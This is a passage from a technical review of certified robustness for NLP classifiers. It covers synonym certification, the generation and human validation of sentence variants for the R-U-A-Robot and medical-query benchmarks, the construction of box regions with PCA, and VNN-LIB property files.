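Jia and colleagues started each word's list with up to eight of its nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted vector space, within a distance limit. At test time they also removed any substitution that made the surrounding text much less probable according to a language model. They fixed the lists from the original sentence and forbade repeated substitution, because a series of small changes in meaning can add up to a large one. When they linked every word to its neighbours, and those to their neighbours, 19,122 of the 50,000 words fell into a single group that contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

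Even a single substitution can change the meaning. Jia and colleagues print randomly chosen reviews on which the attack succeeded. In these, "badly written" became "desperately written", "marred by the songs" became "tempered by the songs", and "incredible" became "unthinkable". Because these examples all come from successful attacks, we can't use them to estimate how often a listed synonym is a bad one. As evidence that the edits keep the label, Jia and colleagues cite human judgements from an earlier paper by Alzantot and colleagues, whose substitution rules they had modified. A later section covers how to check the meaning of generated sentences.

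A long film review can keep its meaning despite a few poor synonyms, because dozens of other words still show that the writer disliked the film. In a short question to a chatbot, a single poor synonym can change the meaning. If a list allowed "humane" for "human", then "Are you human?" would become "Are you humane?", which is no longer a question about the chatbot's identity. A language model used to filter out improbable text would probably not remove it, because it is fluent English. Typing errors are safer, since a reader can usually recover the intended word.

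The list can also distort what a network learns. Jia and colleagues noticed that a network can achieve high certified accuracy by relying on words that have no substitutes on the list. To prevent this, they deleted every word outside the 50,000-word vocabulary. But 24,389 words inside the vocabulary have no neighbours either, so some of the incentive must remain.

### Why the scores do not form a ranking

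It is tempting to line up the certified accuracies from these papers and read off the best method.

| Work | Permitted edits | Data and network | Certified | Exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Synonyms for any number of words | IMDB, convolutional | 74.2% | Too many to check |
| Huang and colleagues | Up to 3 synonyms | SST, convolutional | 44.5% | 76.5% |
| Welbl and colleagues | Deletion of any words in the first sentence | SNLI, attention-based | 18.4% | Short texts only |
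| Zhang and colleagues | Up to 2 deletions and 2 synonyms | SST2, LSTM | 72.5% | 77.0% |

No two rows describe the same problem. Welbl and colleagues do not test whether the label stays the same, and Jia and colleagues allow many more simultaneous changes than the others. The synonym lists, word vectors, networks and training methods also differ.

Closer comparisons by Zhang and colleagues show how much these differences matter. For up to three synonyms on SST2, their LSTM had a certified accuracy of 73.3%, while the convolutional network from Huang and colleagues had 44.5%. Exhaustive checking gave 77.9% and 76.5%, so the two networks were almost equally robust, and nearly all of the 28.8-point gap came from how well the bounds fitted each network. The word list may matter too. On IMDB with up to two synonyms, ARC certified 71.0% of reviews with the lists and set-up of Jia and colleagues,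 and 79.6% with a different list and set-up.

Later research has improved well on the scores of 2019 to 2021 but hasn't settled on a common test. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) trains networks to be less sensitive to changes in their input and certifies the result. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also bound how quickly that sensitivity can change, and report certified accuracy up to 23.4% better than earlier methods. *CluCERT* (2025) applies randomised smoothing, which gives statistical guarantees from random samples, to ChatGPT-3.5. It draws 1,000 edited versions of each input from a synonym pool that combines the dictionary WordNet with neighbouring word vectors and specialist word lists. *AdaptDel* (2025), which covers insertions and deletions as well as substitutions, warns that one of its comparisons is uneven because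 the rival method has to withstand only substitutions. It adds that a single certified accuracy doesn't show how robustness changes as the number of edits grows.

Which of two verifiers certifies more sentences can depend on how the network was trained. Zhang and colleagues compared ARC with an older verifier, POPQORN, on 100 sentences with up to three synonyms. On a network trained with ARC, and therefore to suit ARC's bounds, ARC certified 67% of the sentences and POPQORN 22%, though POPQORN crashed on 45%. On an ordinarily trained network, ARC certified 5% and POPQORN 28%. POPQORN took 12.7 minutes per sentence and ARC took 0.17 seconds.

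## Generating sentence variants and checking that they keep their meaning

People typing to a chatbot swap synonyms, hit the wrong key, leave words out, and phrase the same question in ways that no list contains. To build a region that covers such changes, a builder needs examples of them, which usually come from a program that generates variants of each labelled sentence. In their later experiments, Casadio and colleagues gave each sentence up to 16 variants: five with typing errors, six with changes to words, and five rewritten by a language model. For the positive class alone, this produced about 54,400 sentences for R-U-A-Robot and 15,824 for the medical data.

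The more a program can change a sentence, the less safe it is to give the variant the original's label. Changing one letter rarely alters the meaning, but the result is barely different from the original. A language model can produce wording that another person might use, but it can just as easily produce a different question.

### Rules for letters and words

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021) describes simple rules that imitate everyday noise in text. The letter rules pick a random word and insert a letter, delete one, double one, swap two neighbours, or replace a letter with one beside it on the keyboard. In the version that Casadio and colleagues use, the word must have at least three letters, and the first and last never change. "Are you a robot?" can become "Are you a robt?" or "Are you a rboot?", and a reader still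 recognises the question immediately. But changes to very short words can alter the meaning, as when the keyboard rule turns "Are you a bot?" into "Are you a bit?"

Such errors don't hinder a reader, but they can lower a network's performance. When Moradi and Samwald made one random letter edit of this kind per question, BERT's score at sorting questions by type fell from 90.4% to between 76% and 79%.

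The word rules delete a word, repeat one, shuffle a few neighbouring words, change the tense or number of a verb, or negate it. Moradi and Samwald also replaced words with synonyms, but Casadio and colleagues used the language model for that. They also dropped the letter rule that changes capitals, because it made no difference to their embeddings, and the one that uses a list of common misspellings, because few of their sentences contained the listed words.

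Moradi and Samwald asked 20 people to compare variants with their originals. For letter changes, repetition, tense and number, the participants judged that, on average, 94% of the variants were understandable and kept their meaning. For deletion, synonyms, negation and word order, they judged that only 39% still made sense and fitted the original label, 12% made sense but needed a new label, and 49% no longer made sense.

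These figures probably overstate the danger for a chatbot filter, because the tasks included labelling names in a text and scoring how similar two sentences are, where a small edit can easily make the original answer wrong. Moradi and Samwald's annotators were also more lenient than the participants. They checked deletions, negations and synonyms by hand until they had 200 usable variants per dataset, changing the label where necessary. With one edit per text, 68% to 96% of the variants they checked were usable. With up to four deletions, that fell to between 43% and 57%. Part of the gap between the participants and the annotators may come from word order, which only the participants judged.

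Deleting a word is especially likely to change the meaning of a short question. "Are you a robot?" has four words, so deleting one at random has a one in four chance of leaving "Are you a?", which could be about anything. Shuffling can produce labels that conflict with the dataset's own. R-U-A-Robot labels the string "are robot you you a" negative because it is ungrammatical, but a program that shuffles the words of a positive question can produce an almost identical string and label it positive.

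Negation is a stranger choice because a benchmark builder needs edits that preserve the label, and Moradi and Samwald included negation to see whether a model changes its answer when the meaning changes. It works for questions about identity, since "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" is still a question about what the listener is. But Casadio and colleagues excluded it for medical queries because it turns "pain when straightening knee" into "no pain when straightening knee". The new version no longer describes a complaint, so it is unclear whether the filter should treat it as a request for medical advice.

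They also excluded changes of tense and number, because many medical queries are fragments with no suitable verb to change, such as "peritonsillar abscess drainage aftercare.. please help". It is unclear whether the experiments followed this plan. A footnote on one medical test set lists all three excluded rules, and the published counts give six word-level variants per medical sentence, the same as for R-U-A-Robot. The experiments may instead have applied the three remaining rules twice, and the counts fit both explanations.

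### Templates

With a template, the builder writes a pattern and lists the phrases that can fill each slot, and a program produces every combination. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a tool that tests language systems this way. One of its patterns is "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", which yields sentences like "I didn't love the food." Three negations, five verbs and ten things would give 150 sentences. A person has to label only the pattern, as with the rules of the R-U-A-Robot grammar.

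A generated sentence's label is only as reliable as the word lists used to fill the template's slots. CheckList can use a language model to suggest words for a slot, and its suggestions for "I really … the flight" included "enjoyed", "loved" and "regret". The user has to sort these by sentiment by hand before the sentences can be labelled. An optional adjective can also change the label, though less obviously. The R-U-A-Robot guide labels "Are you a nice robot?" as ambiguous, unlike "Are you a robot?".

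CheckList also separates edits by the effect they should have. An invariance test makes an edit that should not change the answer, such as swapping one city for another in a complaint about an airline. When Ribeiro and colleagues tested Google's sentiment service in late 2019, it failed 20.8% of the tests that changed a location. A directional test makes an edit that should change the answer in a known way. For instance, adding "You are lame." to a message must not make its sentiment more positive.

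A region should contain only variants produced by invariance edits, because every vector in it must receive the same class. Whether an edit is of this kind depends on the task. "Is John a teacher?" and "Is John an accredited teacher?" are both questions about John's job, but a system that detects duplicate questions has to tell them apart. Passing an invariance test also doesn't make a model robust in the sense used here. The test only checks whether two answers match, so a filter that misses both "Are you a robot?" and its variant passes. A verification instance also specifies the correct class, so the same filter would fail it.

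### Rewriting by a language model

Casadio and colleagues first used Polyjuice, a version of the small language model GPT-2 fine-tuned on pairs of original and edited sentences. It produces counterfactuals, which are sentences that differ from the original in some controlled respect. The user chooses the type of edit and can fix its location by replacing part of the sentence with a placeholder. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) uses eight types of edit: negation, changes of quantity, insertion, deletion, restructuring, shuffling, and two kinds of word or phrase swap.

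Choosing the type and place of an edit doesn't determine the new sentence's label. *AutoCAD* (2022) points out that people still have to label Polyjuice's outputs, because the model doesn't target a particular class. This is acceptable for exploring how a classifier reacts to changes, but it makes Polyjuice risky for generating variants that are meant to inherit the original sentence's label. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) also reports that some outputs still contained placeholder words, which had to be removed before anyone rated the sentences.

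In their later experiments, Casadio and colleagues replaced Polyjuice with Vicuna-13b, hoping for more varied rewording. The prompt was "Rephrase this sentence 5 times:" followed by the sentence. It didn't mention the class, the chatbot or the purpose of the exercise, so the model had no information about what must stay fixed. As a result, a question about whether the user was talking to a human became a question about enjoying conversation.

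The medical rewrites also contain errors. Vicuna rewrote "Hair loss!" as "Thy scalp doth reveal a lack of locks!" and "Where did my period go??" as "I seem to have misplaced my period", which treats the question as being about a lost object. To a user's question about why skipping food during the day caused headaches, it added an explanation, "Headaches can be triggered by low blood sugar", followed by a question about why this happens. It changed "How long will I be contagious?" to "How many years will I be contagious?"

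Most of these variants are bad paraphrases, but nearly all are still medical queries, so their two-class label is still correct. The errors would matter more if the benchmark kept the original risk levels, since an invented symptom or cause can make a query more or less urgent. Robot questions leave less room for error, because the label no longer applies if a rewrite drops the reference to what the listener is.

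The table below applies each kind of generator to one question. The Polyjuice and Vicuna rows are plausible outputs, not recorded ones.

| Generator | A variant of "Are you a robot?" | What the builder controls | What is left to chance or the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter rule | Are you a robt? | Kind and number of errors | Which word and letter |
| Word deletion | Are you a? | Number of deletions | Which word, and so whether the question survives |
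| Negation rule | Are you not a robot? | The change to the verb | Very little |
| Template | Am I talking to a machine? | Every permitted phrase | Nothing, if the program lists all combinations |
| Polyjuice | Are you a robot or a person? | Type of edit and, optionally, its place | The new words, and the label |
| Vicuna | Would you call yourself mechanical? | The prompt | Everything else |

All of these generators work without using the classifier, unlike attack programs such as HotFlip. Casadio and colleagues mention AdvGLUE, a benchmark that collects such attacks. People need to check attacks even more carefully than random edits, because the search favours edits that make the original label wrong. If an edit changes what a sentence means, a good classifier changes its answer, and the attack program counts that as a success.

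### What human readers found

Casadio and colleagues asked two annotators to judge 290 pairs of an original sentence and a variant. For each dataset, they took ten variants from each letter rule and word rule, and 50 Vicuna rewrites. The annotators rated similarity of meaning from 1 to 4 and grammar from 1 to 3. They also answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether the label was still correct.

The table shows how often each annotator said yes to the question about the label. The last column is calculated from the other two. If one annotator accepts 78% of the variants and the other accepts 70%, the share that both accept must be between 48% and 70%.

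| Data and generator | Pairs | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Accepted by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot, rules | 110 | 88% | 85% | 74–85% |
| R-U-A-Robot, Vicuna | 50 | 78% | 70% | 48–70% |
| Medical, rules | 80 | 90% | 97.5% | 87.5–90% |
| Medical, Vicuna | 50 | 88% | 74% | 62–74% |

For the Vicuna rewrites of R-U-A-Robot queries, the annotators called 20% and 24% of the labels plainly wrong. For the medical rewrites, they were more often unsure than sure of an error. The second annotator was unsure about 26% of the medical labels and called none wrong.

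These samples are small. With 50 sentences, an observed rate of 70% is compatible with a true rate of about 56% to 81%. Ten variants per rule are too few to compare the rules, because a rule that breaks one label in ten would show no failures in about a third of such samples.

The annotators often disagreed about whether a variant kept its original label. Casadio and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings match perfectly and around 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. The correlation was 0.29 for the label, 0.43 for grammar, and moderate for similarity of meaning. The annotators disagreed about grammar because one counted typing errors as bad grammar and the other did not.

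The 0.29 is harder to interpret. The calculation treats the answers as numbers (1 for yes, 2 for no, 3 for unsure), so it counts "yes" against "unsure" as a bigger disagreement than "yes" against "no", which makes little sense. Such measures also tend to come out low when nearly every answer is the same. It would have been more useful to report how often the annotators gave the same answer, and to have a third person settle the disputes.

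A variant can stay close in meaning to the original sentence but no longer fit its label. One R-U-A-Robot query asks whether feeling emotions would make "you a computer or an actual human", while its variant asks whether it would make "it a machine or a person". Both annotators rated the two as close in meaning but said the label no longer held, because the variant drops the word "you". An automatic measure of similarity is likely to miss this.

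### Cosine similarity

To filter variants automatically, Casadio and colleagues compared each variant's embedding with that of its original. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. For $u=(3,4)$ and $v=(4,3)$, the numerator is $12+12=24$ and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is $24/25=0.96$. For $u$ and $(4,-3)$, it is $(12-12)/25=0$. Casadio and colleagues kept variants that scored above 0.6, which allows an angle of up to 53 degrees.

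With their small encoder, the filter kept the following shares of the positive variants.

| Variants | R-U-A-Robot | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| Letter rules | 87.8% | 96.1% |
| Word rules | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| Vicuna | 67.0% | 92.1% |

The filter is strictest with Vicuna, as one would hope. But it rejects 12% of the typing errors in R-U-A-Robot, which people can generally read easily, and hardly any of the word edits, which include deletion, negation and shuffling. Moradi and Samwald's participants had worried about those three edits. An encoder can place "Are you not a robot?" very close to "Are you a robot?" and place misspellings of "robot" far apart, so the filter's results depend on the encoder as much as on what the sentences mean.

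The choice of encoder also affects which variants are kept. An encoder with 2.7 billion parameters kept 82.0% of the Vicuna variants for R-U-A-Robot, while the small one kept 67.0%. All three encoders kept only about 12.5% of the word edits for the negative queries in R-U-A-Robot, although every other group of word edits in both datasets passed at 98% or more. Since the three encoders agree so closely, this low rate seems more likely to come from an error in matching variants to their originals than from a real difference in meaning.

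The check rejects the variants that its encoder places furthest from the original, and some of these will be ordinary questions that the encoder handles badly. If the filter uses the same encoder, discarding these questions leaves the benchmark without the cases where the complete system is most likely to fail.

Casadio and colleagues acknowledge that the percentages of sentences kept do not show whether the filter removed the right ones, and they look for evidence in the verification results. For the networks they trained on the small encoder's regions, filtering raised the share of regions proved from 15.9% to 21.9% on R-U-A-Robot and from 70.6% to 73.5% on the medical data. These gains are weak evidence that the remaining variants keep their meaning, because removing distant variants also makes the regions smaller and so easier to prove. The number of proved R-U-A-Robot regions that contained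 a sentence of the wrong class, a fault known as embedding error, rose from one to three out of 3,400.

Two people had already rated 290 pairs, so a better test would have been to run those pairs through the filter and count how many good variants it rejects and how many bad ones it keeps. Without that comparison, the share of bad variants left after filtering is uncertain. If 24% of Vicuna's R-U-A-Robot labels are wrong, as the second annotator judged, and the filter keeps 67% of the variants, that share could be anywhere from zero, if the filter removes every bad variant, to 36%, if it removes only good ones.

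### Word overlap

ROUGE-N counts the runs of $N$ consecutive words that two sentences share. Precision is the share of the variant's runs that also occur in the original, and recall is the share of the original's runs that also occur in the variant.

If the original is "are you a robot" and the variant is "are you really a robot", all four original words survive, so single-word recall is 4/4. Precision is 4/5 because "really" is new. The word pairs are "are you", "you a" and "a robot" in the original, and "are you", "you really", "really a" and "a robot" in the variant. Two pairs match, so precision is 2/4 and recall is 2/3. No run of three words matches, so precision and recall for three-word runs are both zero.

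A high ROUGE-N score doesn't mean that a variant has kept its label. "Are you a chump?", a negative query in R-U-A-Robot, shares three of its four words with "Are you a robot?", while the valid variant "Is this a machine?" shares only one. ROUGE-N is useful for checking whether a generator is rewording sentences or copying them. After the small encoder filtered them, Vicuna's variants of R-U-A-Robot queries had a precision of 0.57 for single words, 0.34 for word pairs and 0.21 for three-word sequences, so the model was reusing many words but in new combinations.

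Casadio and colleagues compare the scores before and after filtering. Recall for single words rose from 0.281 to 0.635, and they suggest that the filter removed variants shorter than their originals. But the two figures can't both be averages over the same collection of variants. The filter kept 67% of the variants, so if those averaged 0.635, the full collection must average at least $0.67 \times 0.635 = 0.43$, even if every rejected variant scored zero. The discrepancy is larger in the medical figures, where the filter kept 92% of the variants and recall still rose from 0.230 to 0.553.

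Another apparent problem with the unfiltered scores is that precision was higher for pairs of words (0.557) than for single words (0.500). Two sentences that share a pair also share both words in it, so longer runs should score no higher than shorter ones, except in rare cases with repeated words. The columns may come from different calculations. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the comparison is not evidence of what the filter removes.

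### How a few bad variants spoil many regions

An error rate that is tolerable for single sentences becomes serious when the builder groups variants into regions. Each region in these experiments contains up to five Vicuna rewrites. If 20% of the rewrites have the wrong label and the errors are independent, a region with five rewrites has a $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%, chance of containing at least one sentence that doesn't belong there. At an error rate of 24%, the chance is 75%.

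The real proportion is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster. If Vicuna misunderstands a sentence once, it may do so in several variants. Filtering will also have removed some of the bad variants. Even so, if each of a region's 16 variants had an independent 2% chance of being bad, 28% of the regions would contain at least one. As with a badly chosen synonym, a network that classifies the bad variant correctly then fails the instance, while one that misclassifies it may pass.

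### A procedure for checking variants

No automatic measure available to Casadio and colleagues could replace reading the variants, but reading all of them is impractical. Moradi and Samwald needed about a minute per variant, and at that speed one person would need more than 900 hours to read the 54,400 R-U-A-Robot variants. A workable procedure combines a fast automatic filter with a manually checked sample large enough to measure what the filter misses.

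1. **Generate.** The builder writes down which edits should preserve the label for this particular task and leaves out the rest, as Casadio and colleagues did with negation for medical queries. A prompt for a language model should state what has to stay fixed, for instance that every version must still ask whether the listener is a human or a machine. Each variant keeps a record of its original and its generator.

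2. **Filter.** The program removes duplicates, empty answers and leftover placeholders, and then applies a similarity threshold. The builder sets that threshold on pairs that people have already rated, preferably with a different encoder from the one in the system under test.

3. **Sample for human review.** Reviewers read a random sample of the variants that passed, drawn separately for each generator and class. Two people label each one independently and a third settles disagreements. If 300 variants contain no wrong label, the true error rate is probably below 1%. With 50, the same result only rules out rates above about 6%. The reviewers should also read some of the rejected variants, to find out whether the filter is throwing away good questions. A current language model would probably write better variants than Vicuna-13b and could read far more of them than a person can, but its judgements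 need checking against the human labels too, especially if the same model wrote the sentences.

4. **Report the rejection rate.** The benchmark's documentation gives the number of variants requested, returned, filtered out and rejected by reviewers, for each generator and class.

The counts in the last step can reveal problems that an overall percentage hides. In the filtering experiment, five Vicuna rewrites for each of the 2,890 positive R-U-A-Robot sentences would have made 14,450, but the collection contained 12,223, of which 8,190 passed the filter. The shortfall was larger for non-medical queries, where five rewrites per sentence would have made 5,260 but only 1,137 were available to filter. A builder who uses these rewrites to check whether non-medical queries fall inside the medical regions has about a fifth of the planned number.

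## Turning variants into regions that a verifier can read

Once a builder has checked a sentence's variants, a program must convert them into vectors and draw a region around them. Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with the question "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" and six variants from the word rules, such as "Can u tell me if you were a chatbot?" The seven sentences together give one region. R-U-A-Robot has 3,400 positive sentences after merging, so repeating the procedure for each one gives 3,400 regions.

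### From seven sentences to thirty pairs of bounds

ANTONIO passes each sentence through Sentence-BERT, an encoder that returns one vector for the whole sentence. The seven vectors form a table with seven rows and 384 columns. ANTONIO can then optionally rotate the axes of the vector space to line up better with the data, and use principal component analysis (PCA) to keep only the directions in which the data vary most. The safeNLP networks take 30 inputs, so each sentence becomes a row of 30 numbers.

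Call the seven shortened rows $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(7)}$. As Jia and colleagues did for interchangeable words, the program takes the lowest and highest value in each coordinate $i$:

$$l_i = \min_k x^{(k)}_i, \qquad u_i = \max_k x^{(k)}_i$$

The region is the hyper-rectangle, or box, of all vectors within these bounds. Here each point represents a whole sentence, already encoded, so the verifier only has to propagate the box through the small classifier. To check whether a new sentence falls inside the region, the builder embeds it, applies the same rotation and reduction, and compares the resulting 30 numbers with their bounds.

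ANTONIO draws separate boxes for letter variants, word variants and rewritten sentences. Ladner and colleagues describe safeNLP as using one box for all the variants of a sentence. This joint box is harder to verify than the separate boxes because it contains all of them, along with vectors that combine, say, the lowest value of one coordinate from a typing error with the highest value of another from a Vicuna rewrite.

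### Why a box and not a tighter shape

Several shapes could enclose the same points. An ε-ball contains every vector within distance ε of a centre $\hat{x}$:

$$\{x : \|x - \hat{x}\| \le \varepsilon\}$$

With ordinary straight-line distance, this is a round ball. If distance instead means the largest difference in any one coordinate, the same formula gives the ε-cube. In $m$ dimensions, the cube's corners are farther than ε from the centre, at a straight-line distance of $\varepsilon\sqrt{m}$. For ε = 0.05, that is 0.27 with 30 coordinates and 0.98 with 384. An ε-cube is a hyper-rectangle whose sides all have length 2ε.

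The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them all, along with every straight line between any two vectors in the region. It consists of all weighted averages

$$\sum_k \lambda_k x^{(k)}, \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k \lambda_k = 1.$$

In two dimensions, the convex hull has the outline of a rubber band stretched around the points. Casadio and colleagues regard the hull as the ideal shape but reject it because it requires too much computation. Constructing one around $p$ points in $m$ dimensions can take on the order of $p^{m/2}$ steps, or about $10^{53}$ for 3,400 sentences and 30 coordinates.

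For a single sentence and its variants, though, the main problem with the hull is that it's too thin, not that it takes too much computation. Seven points span at most six directions, so their hull is a triangle in more dimensions, and the formula for weighted averages describes it completely. But in a 30-dimensional space it has no volume, so a new wording would almost never land exactly on it. Casadio and colleagues dismiss faster methods that approximate a hull from the inside because the results contain almost no sentences, and an exact hull around seven points has much the same defect.

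A box errs in the other direction, by including too much. It has $2^{30}$ corners, more than a billion, but the builder knows of only seven sentences inside it. The extra space can include wordings that nobody generated, but it can also include sentences with a different meaning.

Between the two shapes lies the zonotope. It starts from a centre $c$ and adds several fixed vectors $g_k$, each multiplied by any number from −1 to 1:

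$$c + \sum_k \lambda_k g_k, \qquad -1 \le \lambda_k \le 1$$

Zonotopes, such as tilted boxes, can follow the data more closely than upright boxes and take little computation to construct, but Casadio and colleagues note that most leading verifiers don't accept them as input. A builder can still use them, because the multipliers $\lambda_k$ form a box. The conversion from multipliers to vectors is linear, so the builder can fold it into the first layer of the classifier and give the verifier an ordinary box of multipliers. Each region then needs its own version of the network file.

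### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose four wordings of one question have the embeddings (1, 1), (2, 2.2), (3, 2.9) and (4, 4.1). The first coordinate runs from 1 to 4 and the second from 1 to 4.1, so the smallest axis-aligned box around the points has an area of $3 \times 3.1 = 9.3$. The points lie close to a diagonal line, which leaves most of the box empty. A sentence of the other class at (1.5, 3.5) falls inside the box, even though it is far from the line.

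Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives each point $(x, y)$ the new coordinates

$$a = \frac{x+y}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b = \frac{y-x}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Now $a$ runs from 1.414 to 5.728 and $b$ from −0.071 to 0.141. The area is about 0.915, a tenth of what it was. The sentence from the other class has $a = 3.54$, which is within bounds, but $b = 1.41$, which is far outside them.

This gain depends on letting the sides have different lengths. The rotation makes squares worse, increasing the area of the smallest square around the four points from 9.6 to 18.6. Ladner and colleagues call safeNLP's regions hypercubes in one paragraph and hyper-rectangles in another. The regions' stated purpose is to be more adaptable than ε-cubes, which only makes sense if they are hyper-rectangles.

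### How the program chooses the rotation

With 384 coordinates nobody can pick the angle by eye. Casadio and colleagues use the singular value decomposition, which factors the table of embeddings $X$ as

$$X = U \Sigma V^{*}.$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions, ordered by how far the data extend along them, and $X_{\text{rot}} = XV$ gives each sentence's coordinates along those directions. This rotates the data but keeps the box aligned with the axes, so the verifier still receives plain lower and upper bounds.

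The stated aim is the tightest possible box, but the decomposition doesn't minimise area or volume. In the example, it turns the axes by 45.5 degrees and gives an area of 0.96, slightly larger than the 0.915 at 45 degrees. The published formula also measures how far the data extend from the origin rather than from their centre. If the four points all lay 100 units higher, the main direction would point from the origin towards the group, and the area would return to about 9.3. Subtracting the average vector first avoids this.

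All the regions also have to share one rotation because the classifier takes the rotated coordinates as input. A rotation that suits the whole dataset may fit the seven versions of one question badly.

The rotation may not matter when PCA follows it, as in ANTONIO's flow chart. PCA finds the directions of greatest variation whichever way the axes pointed beforehand, so the 30 numbers come out the same except perhaps for their signs. Any benefit from lining up the axes then comes from PCA. Casadio and colleagues let users omit either step. A separate rotation is useful to a builder who keeps all 384 coordinates, or who rotates after the reduction to fit the positive sentences alone.

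### Keeping sentences of the other class out

ANTONIO can also build one region around many different sentences. The largest candidate is a single box around every positive sentence in the training data. This box usually contains negative sentences too, so the tool shrinks it to exclude them.

Casadio and colleagues' program goes through the sentences of the wrong class one at a time. If a sentence lies inside the box, the program finds the nearer of the two bounds on each coordinate and counts how many positive sentences the box would lose if that bound moved just past the unwanted sentence. It then makes the cut that loses the fewest.

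In the upright box above, the unwanted sentence is at (1.5, 3.5). Raising the lower bound of the first coordinate above 1.5 excludes it but also loses (1, 1). Lowering the upper bound of the second coordinate below 3.5 instead loses only (4, 4.1). If the program makes the first cut, the area falls from 9.3 to 7.75, because the method moves only one bound. Recomputing all the bounds from the three remaining points would reduce the area to 3.8 without losing any more sentences.

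Moving the bound just far enough to exclude the unwanted sentence leaves close variants of that sentence inside the region. Casadio and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that such a variant can make the region impossible to verify.

The step size is also a problem. Casadio and colleagues give it as $e^{-100}$, about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. Standard 64-bit arithmetic keeps around 16 significant digits, so adding a step that small to 1.5 returns exactly 1.5. Unless the code handles the boundary differently, the unwanted sentence stays on the edge of the box, and the property still covers it. A step of one millionth would be safer.

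Clustering divides the positive sentences into groups, and each group then gets its own box. The k-means algorithm starts with $k$ centres, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. With two groups, the example splits into its lower and upper pairs of points. Each pair's box has an area of 1.2, and neither box contains the unwanted sentence.

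| Region around the four points | Total area | Contains (1.5, 3.5)? |
|---|---|---|
| One upright box | 9.3 | Yes |
| The same box after one shrinking cut | 7.75 | No, but it has lost (1, 1) |
| Two clustered boxes | 2.4 | No |
| One box after a 45-degree rotation | 0.915 | No |
| Convex hull | 0.5 | No |
| Four ε-cubes with ε = 0.05 | 0.04 | No |

Casadio and colleagues tried 50, 100, 200 and 250 clusters. Clustering doesn't guarantee that the regions exclude the unwanted sentences, so they combined it with shrinking. Also, nobody can say in advance what each cluster will mean, because k-means groups whatever the encoder placed close together and the builder chooses the number of clusters.

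A box around one sentence and its variants is easier to interpret, because the sentences that define it are all supposed to be versions of the same question. If a verifier refutes the property, the builder at least knows which question the failure concerns. These boxes are the semantic regions that safeNLP uses. They can still contain sentences of the other class, and a later section reports how often they do.

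### What dimension reduction discards

PCA subtracts the average embedding $\mu$ and measures what is left along 30 perpendicular directions. With those directions as the columns of a matrix $P$, an embedding $x$ becomes

$$z = P^{\top}(x - \mu).$$

Casadio and colleagues take this step because it makes training and verification faster and reduces the slack in the verifier's bounds. The drawback is that the classifier never receives the other 354 coordinates.

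PCA keeps the directions with the most variation and doesn't use the labels, so it can drop a direction that varies little but separates two meanings. In the four-point example, PCA would keep the long coordinate $a$ and drop the short coordinate $b$, the only one that kept the other class's sentence out of the region. On $a$ alone, the region is the interval from 1.414 to 5.728, which contains that sentence, at 3.54.

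For the two safety datasets, the loss from the reduction seems modest on average, since the ordinarily trained classifiers still label about 94% of the test queries correctly from 30 numbers. But a proof covers every vector in a region, so a few sentences that the reduction has pushed together can matter even when average accuracy is high. Benchmark builders should report how much of the variation the retained coordinates account for, and they could check whether sentences of opposite classes have moved closer together.

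The guarantee therefore concerns the reduced vectors. If a verifier proves the property on a box $B$, the result covers every original embedding $x$ for which $P^{\top}(x-\mu)$ lies in $B$. That set is bounded in 30 directions and unbounded in the other 354, so some of its members lie very far from the sentence at its centre. The proof correctly establishes that the classifier can't distinguish them from that sentence, but not that they mean the same thing.

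The proof also depends on the exact $\mu$ and $P$ that the builder used. If a developer later refits PCA on new data, "Are you a robot?" gets 30 different numbers, and the old proofs no longer describe what the filter does with it. A benchmark should publish $\mu$ and $P$ along with the classifier, because nobody can work out which sentences a region contains without them.

### Writing the property file

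ANTONIO automatically converts the classifier to ONNX and each box to VNN-LIB. ONNX describes a network as a series of operations, such as matrix multiplications and ReLUs, with their weights. The VNN-LIB file refers to the network's inputs and outputs by position.

For the rotated box in the example, with `Y0` as the score of the correct class, the property is:

```
; bounds on the two rotated coordinates
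(assert (and (<= 1.4142 X0) (<= X0 5.7276)))
(assert (and (<= -0.0708 X1) (<= X1 0.1415)))

; a counterexample: the wrong class scores at least as high
(assert (<= Y0 Y1))
```

A program that writes such files has to round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, because each bound touches one of the sentences. For example, the exact upper bound of the second coordinate is 0.14142…. Rounding it to the nearest four decimals would give 0.1414, which would leave (2, 2.2) outside its own region.

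The file for a safeNLP instance has the same structure, with 30 pairs of bounds. It doesn't record what the coordinates mean, so if an export script swaps two coordinates or the two classes, the file is still valid but specifies a different property. The builder can catch most such mistakes before release by running the original sentences and variants through the whole pipeline, then checking that each vector satisfies the bounds in the file and that the exported network gives the same scores as the trained one.

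### What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no official grammar, so each verifier's developers wrote their own parser, and the parsers differed slightly in what they accepted. Cordeiro and colleagues place the format within a language for linear arithmetic, but Ladner and colleagues list linear constraints among the things it could not express. In practice, a benchmark builder could rely only on simple bounds.

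It also assumed one network with one input and one output. Benchmark builders worked around this limit by changing the network. One competition benchmark, LinearizeNN, needed a condition that compared the output with the input, so its builders added a connection that copies the input into the output. When a property involved several networks, people merged the networks into one. Roy and colleagues object that the merged file is not the one deployed, and that merging stops a verifier from reusing bounds between copies of the same network.

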